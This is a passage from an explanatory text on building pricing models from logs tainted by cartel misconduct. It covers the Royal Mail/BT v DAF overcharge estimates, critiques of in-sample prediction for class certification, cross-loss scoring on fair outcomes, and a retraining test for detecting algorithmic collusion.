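Every version shows a large overcharge, but the size is uncertain. For a winning bid of 100,000 francs, the target could be anywhere from about 52,000 to 64,000. A court can be cautious by using the lowest estimate of the overcharge. For a designer, that estimate could leave misconduct in the targets, and the highest could teach the model to underbid. A designer could train two models, one on the targets from each end of the range, and check whether their decisions differ enough to matter.

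Comparators need the same test. If the estimate changes a lot when the designer drops one comparator, the targets depend on whether that comparator is a good match.

### Fixing the specification first

The designer should write down the dates, the inputs, the form of the equation and the largest acceptable held-out error before estimating any overcharge, to avoid choosing a model for the result it gives. This is easy with the forecasting approach, which fits only clean records, because the designer can hide the tainted prices until the specification is final. If new evidence justifies a later change, the designer should report both versions.

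### Royal Mail and BT v DAF

A British damages case shows how much competent experts can disagree even with the same data. In 2016 the European Commission found that DAF and four other truck makers had colluded between January 1997 and January 2011. They had coordinated list prices as well as the timing and pricing of new emissions technology. Royal Mail and BT, which had bought many trucks from DAF, sued for damages, and the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal (2023) heard the case. Both sides' experts used regressions with a dummy variable for the cartel period.

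| | Harvey, for Royal Mail and BT | Neven, for DAF |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate using data from before the cartel | 11.6% (1995–2003) | −0.7% to −0.5% (1995–2017) |
| Estimate from 2004–2017 | 6.7% to 14.7%, depending on the truck | −0.5% to +0.4% |
| Variation in prices explained | 94% and 97% | about 95% |

Both experts' models fitted the data almost equally well, so fit could not show who was right. Gupta and Lux (2025) explain why in *Surfacing the Hidden Assumptions of the In-Sample Prediction Method*. R-squared, the usual measure of fit, shows how closely a model matches the recorded prices, not whether it correctly predicts prices without the misconduct. The margin of error did not help either. Harvey's figure of 11.6% had a 95% confidence interval of only 11.3% to 11.9%, but such an interval is reliable only if the equation is right, which the experts disputed. They disagreed on four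 main points.

**Separate or pooled periods.** DAF's records did not give the cost of individual trucks until after 2003. Harvey used the early data to compare prices before and during the cartel, and the later data to compare prices during and after it, so that the cartel's start and end could have different effects. He warned that prices might have stayed high after 2011, which would make his second estimate too low. Neven pooled all the years, arguing that the better data would improve the estimated effect of cost. A 1% rise in cost went with a price rise of only 0.34% in Harvey's early model and just over 1% in his later one. This suggested that the early cost data were poor. The tribunal did not think it possible or necessary to decide which approach was better.

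DAF sold trucks in pounds but had most of its costs in euros, and the pound rose from about €1.20 to more than €1.40 between 1996 and 1998, just as the cartel began. Suppose £1 is worth €1, and a truck sells for £100 and costs €80 to make. The pound then rises by 10%, but the price stays at £100. Harvey converted prices to euros, so he would see the price rise to €110 with no increase in cost, and attribute the rise to the cartel. Neven converted costs to pounds at DAF's internal rate, which was roughly an average of the previous year's rates. He would still put the cost at £80, so he would find no cartel effect. Under competition, rival truck makers would eventually have cut the price to about £91, which restores the original margin of €20. Harvey was right if they would have done so almost at once, but Neven was closer if it would have taken a year or more. The tribunal had no good evidence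 on how quickly prices would have fallen.

During the financial crisis, DAF's annual sales in the UK fell from over 13,000 trucks in 2008 to about 6,000 in 2010. Neven relied on his equation's ordinary adjustment for demand. Harvey added a dummy variable for each year from 2008 to 2010, which in effect removed those years from the estimate. At the trial he revealed that his first version, without these dummies, had given an overcharge of only 1–2%, which he had not mentioned in his reports. With the dummies, the estimate was 6–14%. When Neven tried the dummies in his own model, ending the last one in June 2010 instead of December reduced his estimate of the overcharge from 2.8% to 0.6%.

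The tribunal criticised Harvey for changing the model after an unhelpful result and for not being open about it, but it did not reject the change. DAF normally built trucks to order, but cancellations during the crisis left it with finished trucks and no buyers, which may have changed how it set prices.

**Emissions standards.** The experts agreed that DAF's profit margins rose with each new standard. Harvey attributed this to the cartel, and Neven to other improvements that customers were willing to pay for. They agreed that the obvious placebo test was a standard introduced outside the cartel period. None was suitable, because the early data were too coarse and the cartel had already discussed the first standard introduced after it ended. The tribunal sided with Harvey, partly because of documents showing, for example, that in 1998 the cartel members agreed on an extra charge of 4,500–5,000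 guilders for heavy trucks that met one new standard.

The tribunal thought the truth about currency lay between the two experts' positions, somewhat closer to Neven's, and it was evenly divided on the crisis. It declined to calculate a figure from these views, calling that "an exercise in spurious accuracy". English law allows a court to estimate damages with a "broad axe" once claimants have proved some loss, and the tribunal set the overcharge at 5%, about half of what the claimants had sought. Royal Mail had spent about £261 million and BT £45 million, so the overcharge comes to roughly £13 million for Royal Mail and £2.2 million for BT, before tax and financing costs.

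### From a total to a target for each record

The tribunal applied 5% to every year and to both buyers because varying it would have implied more precision than the evidence allowed. A uniform rate is reasonable for a single payment, but it can produce bad training targets. Suppose the cartel added 2% in its first half and 8% in its second, with equal sales in each. The total overcharge would be about right, but the targets would be about 3% too low for the earlier trucks and 3% too high for the later ones. A model that has the emissions standard as an input could learn this error and overprice the newest trucks, which are the ones it would be selling.

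The 5% was also an average for all of DAF's British customers, most of whom bought through dealers. Royal Mail and BT negotiated directly with DAF, but they had bought too few trucks for a reliable separate estimate. Neven thought large customers might have suffered less, and Harvey gave reasons why they might have suffered more. The tribunal did not have to settle this, but the answer would affect a pricing model that accounts for customer size.

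American courts often need to know who was harmed as well as the total harm. Before buyers can sue as a group, a judge may ask whether the misconduct harmed all or nearly all of them. Some plaintiffs' experts fit a regression, predict the but-for price of each purchase, and count a purchase as overcharged if its actual price was higher. *Why This Popular Class Cert. Approach Doesn't Measure Up* (Saravia and Ramsey, 2025) lists ten cases in which experts used this method. The experts found that at least 93% of the buyers were harmed, and the judges allowed every group claim.

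Saravia and Ramsey object that the method's overcharge for a purchase is the average overcharge plus the residual. Anything the regression leaves out therefore counts as misconduct. In their example, two purchases during a cartel cost $12 and $10, and two outside it also cost $12 and $10. The cartel had no effect, and the regression correctly estimates an average overcharge of zero. But it predicts a but-for price of $11 for each purchase, so the method counts the $12 purchase during the cartel as overcharged.

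If a cartel had no effect and the residuals are symmetric, each purchase has a 50% chance of looking overcharged. Experts usually count a buyer as harmed if at least one purchase looks overcharged. If the residuals are also independent, the chance of wrongly counting a buyer with n purchases as harmed is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% for two purchases and 97% for five.

Gupta and Lux add that the method gives the correct effect on each purchase only if the regression's coefficients are exactly right and nothing outside the regression influences the lawful price. More data can make the coefficients more accurate but cannot remove outside influences on the price.

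These critics have an interest in the dispute. Saravia and Ramsey work at Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that provides expert evidence in lawsuits, and both worked for the defence in one of the ten cases. Gupta and Lux's article also appears on the firm's website. But the critics' arguments are mathematical, so readers can check them. Cornerstone Research's *Why the In-Sample Prediction Approach Fails as a Reliable Method* notes that the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics* published a technical version of Saravia and Ramsey's arguments.

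Supporters of the method reply that the gap between the actual and predicted price reliably predicts the effect on each purchase. Gupta and Lux cite a defence by McClave and McClave (2025) in *Antitrust Magazine* and an article by An (2025), whose model includes a separate effect for each purchase from the start. Supporters could also object that no expert would count harmed buyers after finding an average overcharge of zero. Saravia and Ramsey anticipate this and answer that their example tests whether the method is reliable.

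When the overcharge is large compared with the residuals, the supporters have a point, because the method will rarely miss a buyer who paid it. But however large the average is, the method will still be wrong on about half the purchases by buyers who paid no overcharge.

The targets need not be correct for every purchase, but a correct total is not enough. Random errors in the targets largely cancel during training, and only errors that correlate with an input do lasting harm. In the four-purchase example, both cartel purchases get a target of $11. If the difference between $12 and $10 was due to chance, this does no harm. If the $12 purchase was a premium version and the model can tell the versions apart, it will learn to charge too little for the premium version and too much for the basic one. This would show up in the clean purchases, where predictions would be $1 too low for the premium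 version and $1 too high for the basic one.

The designer should also replace the action in every tainted record, not just in those that look overcharged. Changing the $12 to $11 and leaving the $10 alone would give an average target of $10.50, which is too low.

### Scoring the model on lawful outcomes

The usual way to test a trained model is to compare its actions with a random held-out part of the log. If that part contains the same share of misconduct as the rest, the test favours the wrong model. Suppose again that cost in the 100-week log stays at 5, so the lawful price is 20 and the cartel price is 24.

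| Model | Average squared error against the log | Average squared error against lawful prices |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole log (charges 21.6) | 3.84 | 2.56 |
| Lawful (charges 20) | 6.40 | 0 |

The lawful model's squared error against the log is 2.56 higher than that of the other model, whose prices are 1.6 too high (1.6² = 2.56). A designer who picked the model with the lower error would therefore pick the one that had learned the cartel's prices.

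Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, propose training on data that may be tainted and scoring the model on data that is fair. They call the resulting error the cross-loss:

cross-loss = E[ℓ(U, ŷ(X))]

Here U is the fair outcome, ŷ(X) the model's prediction from the inputs X, ℓ the loss and E the average over the fair data. To compare results across datasets, the paper defines resilience as the loss of a model trained on fair data divided by the cross-loss of the model being tested. A resilience of 1 means the tainted training data did no damage.

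In their example, a fair interest rate on a loan equals a base rate minus a term for the applicant's salary. Some loan officers add a term for race, which is positive for non-White applicants and negative for White ones. Postcode has no bearing on the fair rate but correlates with race. If race and postcode both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.6, the results are:

| Training method | Interest rate learned | Cross-loss |
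|---|---|---|
| All inputs | base − salary + race | 1 |
| Race left out | base − salary + 0.6 × postcode | 0.36 |
| Grabowicz and colleagues | base − salary | 0 |

The method first trains a model on all the inputs, including race, so the model doesn't need to use postcode as a substitute for race. For each applicant, it then averages the model's predictions over all races, using the same weights for everyone. These weights are the best fit to the training data.

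Grabowicz and colleagues prove that this minimises the cross-loss, up to a constant, when discrimination adds a fixed amount for each group. If discrimination also raised everyone's interest rate by the same amount, it would be impossible to detect that increase from tainted data alone. This constant matters a great deal for a cartel, although they consider it irrelevant in practice. If the input were a marker for the cartel period instead of race, the method would average prices of 20 and 24 with weights of 60% and 40%. It would then charge 21.6, the same price as copying the log would give. Always setting the marker to "lawful", as suggested earlier, avoids this.

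The researchers also compared their method with others on simulated data. When discrimination was present, their method's resilience stayed high as the correlation between race and a legitimate input increased, while three other methods became less resilient. When the data contained no discrimination, several fairness methods did worse than ordinary training because they corrected a bias that did not exist. Cross-loss therefore detects overcorrection as well as undercorrection.

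In another test, they trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They relabelled half the blond men in the training set as "not blond", then tested the classifier on correct labels. A classifier trained the ordinary way did poorly, especially on blond men, because it used features such as face shape as a substitute for gender. The new method used coloured marks on the photographs to indicate gender, and its cross-loss was close to that of a classifier trained on correct labels. A competing method had the smallest gaps between men and women on two of three measures but the highest cross-loss, so equal results for two groups do not prove that a model is right.

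Fair outcomes are usually unavailable, however, which is why the training data needed correction. Grabowicz and colleagues had no fair labels for two real datasets on reoffending and credit, so they measured accuracy on the recorded outcomes and the gaps between groups.

A designer with some clean records can create a test by planting misconduct in them. For example, the designer could add 4 to the price in 24 of the 60 clean weeks, run the whole procedure from dating the cartel to training the model, and compare the model's prices with the original ones. Planting other patterns, such as an overcharge that builds up slowly or rises with cost, would show which kinds of misconduct the procedure misses. This test extends Grabowicz and colleagues' idea. It cannot show whether the real cartel followed any of the planted patterns.

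### Retraining one seller alone

A pricing model also has to be tested against rivals, because checking that it does not use their prices as an input is not enough. In a preliminary paper, *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) simulated two sellers using the same kind of Q-learning programs as Calvano and colleagues. Even when each program's only input was its own last price, average prices ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. After a program cut its price, it cut it further before returning to the high price, which served as a punishment for the first cut.

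Courthoud tests for collusion between two pricing programs by holding one program's strategy fixed and retraining the other from a state in which it experiments freely. If the two were colluding, the retrained program learns a more profitable strategy that exploits its rival. Retraining brings no gain if the rival always charges the competitive price, because that price is already the best response to itself.

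Each row shows the expected result for the two sellers from earlier examples, who each have a unit cost of 10. Both start at the same price, then one retrains while the other's price stays fixed.

| Starting price | Profit | Best price after retraining | Profit after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 425 | 21 | 605 |
| 25 (competitive) | 1,125 | 25 | 1,125 |
| 40 | 1,800 | 31 | 2,205 |
| 55 (cartel) | 2,025 | 37 | 3,645 |

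A seller can gain by retraining whenever the starting price is above or below the competitive level, so the designer has to look at the direction of the price change as well as the profit. A price cut after retraining suggests undercorrection, and a price rise suggests overcorrection.

Courthoud accepts that real firms could not run this test, because retraining is expensive and all the other programs in the market would have to stop learning. He therefore retrained a program on its own logged data, using the most recent profit and the situation that followed for each combination of situation and action. The retrained programs again chose more competitive prices when they had been colluding, and found no better strategy when the rival was competitive. The results were noisier, however, and profits did not rise significantly when programs could see their rival's prices.

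The version of the test that uses logged data relies on the experiments the programs made while learning, and a cartel's log may contain none. If the two sellers' prices always match, the retrained model will misestimate demand and choose 55 again, so it would pass the test because of the same error that led it to learn the cartel price. A designer who has a reliable estimate of demand can run the test in a simulated market instead.

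### Signs of undercorrection and overcorrection

| Error | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Undercorrection:** tainted weeks in the clean set | Prices near the doubtful dates exceed predictions from clearly clean weeks | Leave out the doubtful weeks |
| **Undercorrection:** an input that the misconduct changed | The estimated overcharge rises when the designer removes the input | Use the input's but-for value |
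| **Undercorrection:** a trained model that copies the misconduct | High accuracy on the tainted log, but large errors on planted misconduct | Correct the targets and rewards, and score on lawful outcomes |
| **Undercorrection:** a price that depends on rivals also charging too much | The model gains by cutting its price when retrained alone | Correct the estimate of demand |
| **Overcorrection:** a price war in the clean set | Predictions are too low for other clean periods, or below cost | Model the price war separately or leave it out |
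| **Overcorrection:** loss of a legitimate premium | Predictions are too low for one product or group in clean records | Add the missing input |
| **Overcorrection:** too strong a push away from bad examples | The model's prices are below those in similar clean records, and it gains by raising them when retrained alone | Weaken the push or train on but-for targets |
| **Either:** a specification chosen for its result | The estimate changes a lot with small changes in dates or controls | Fix the specification in advance and report the range |
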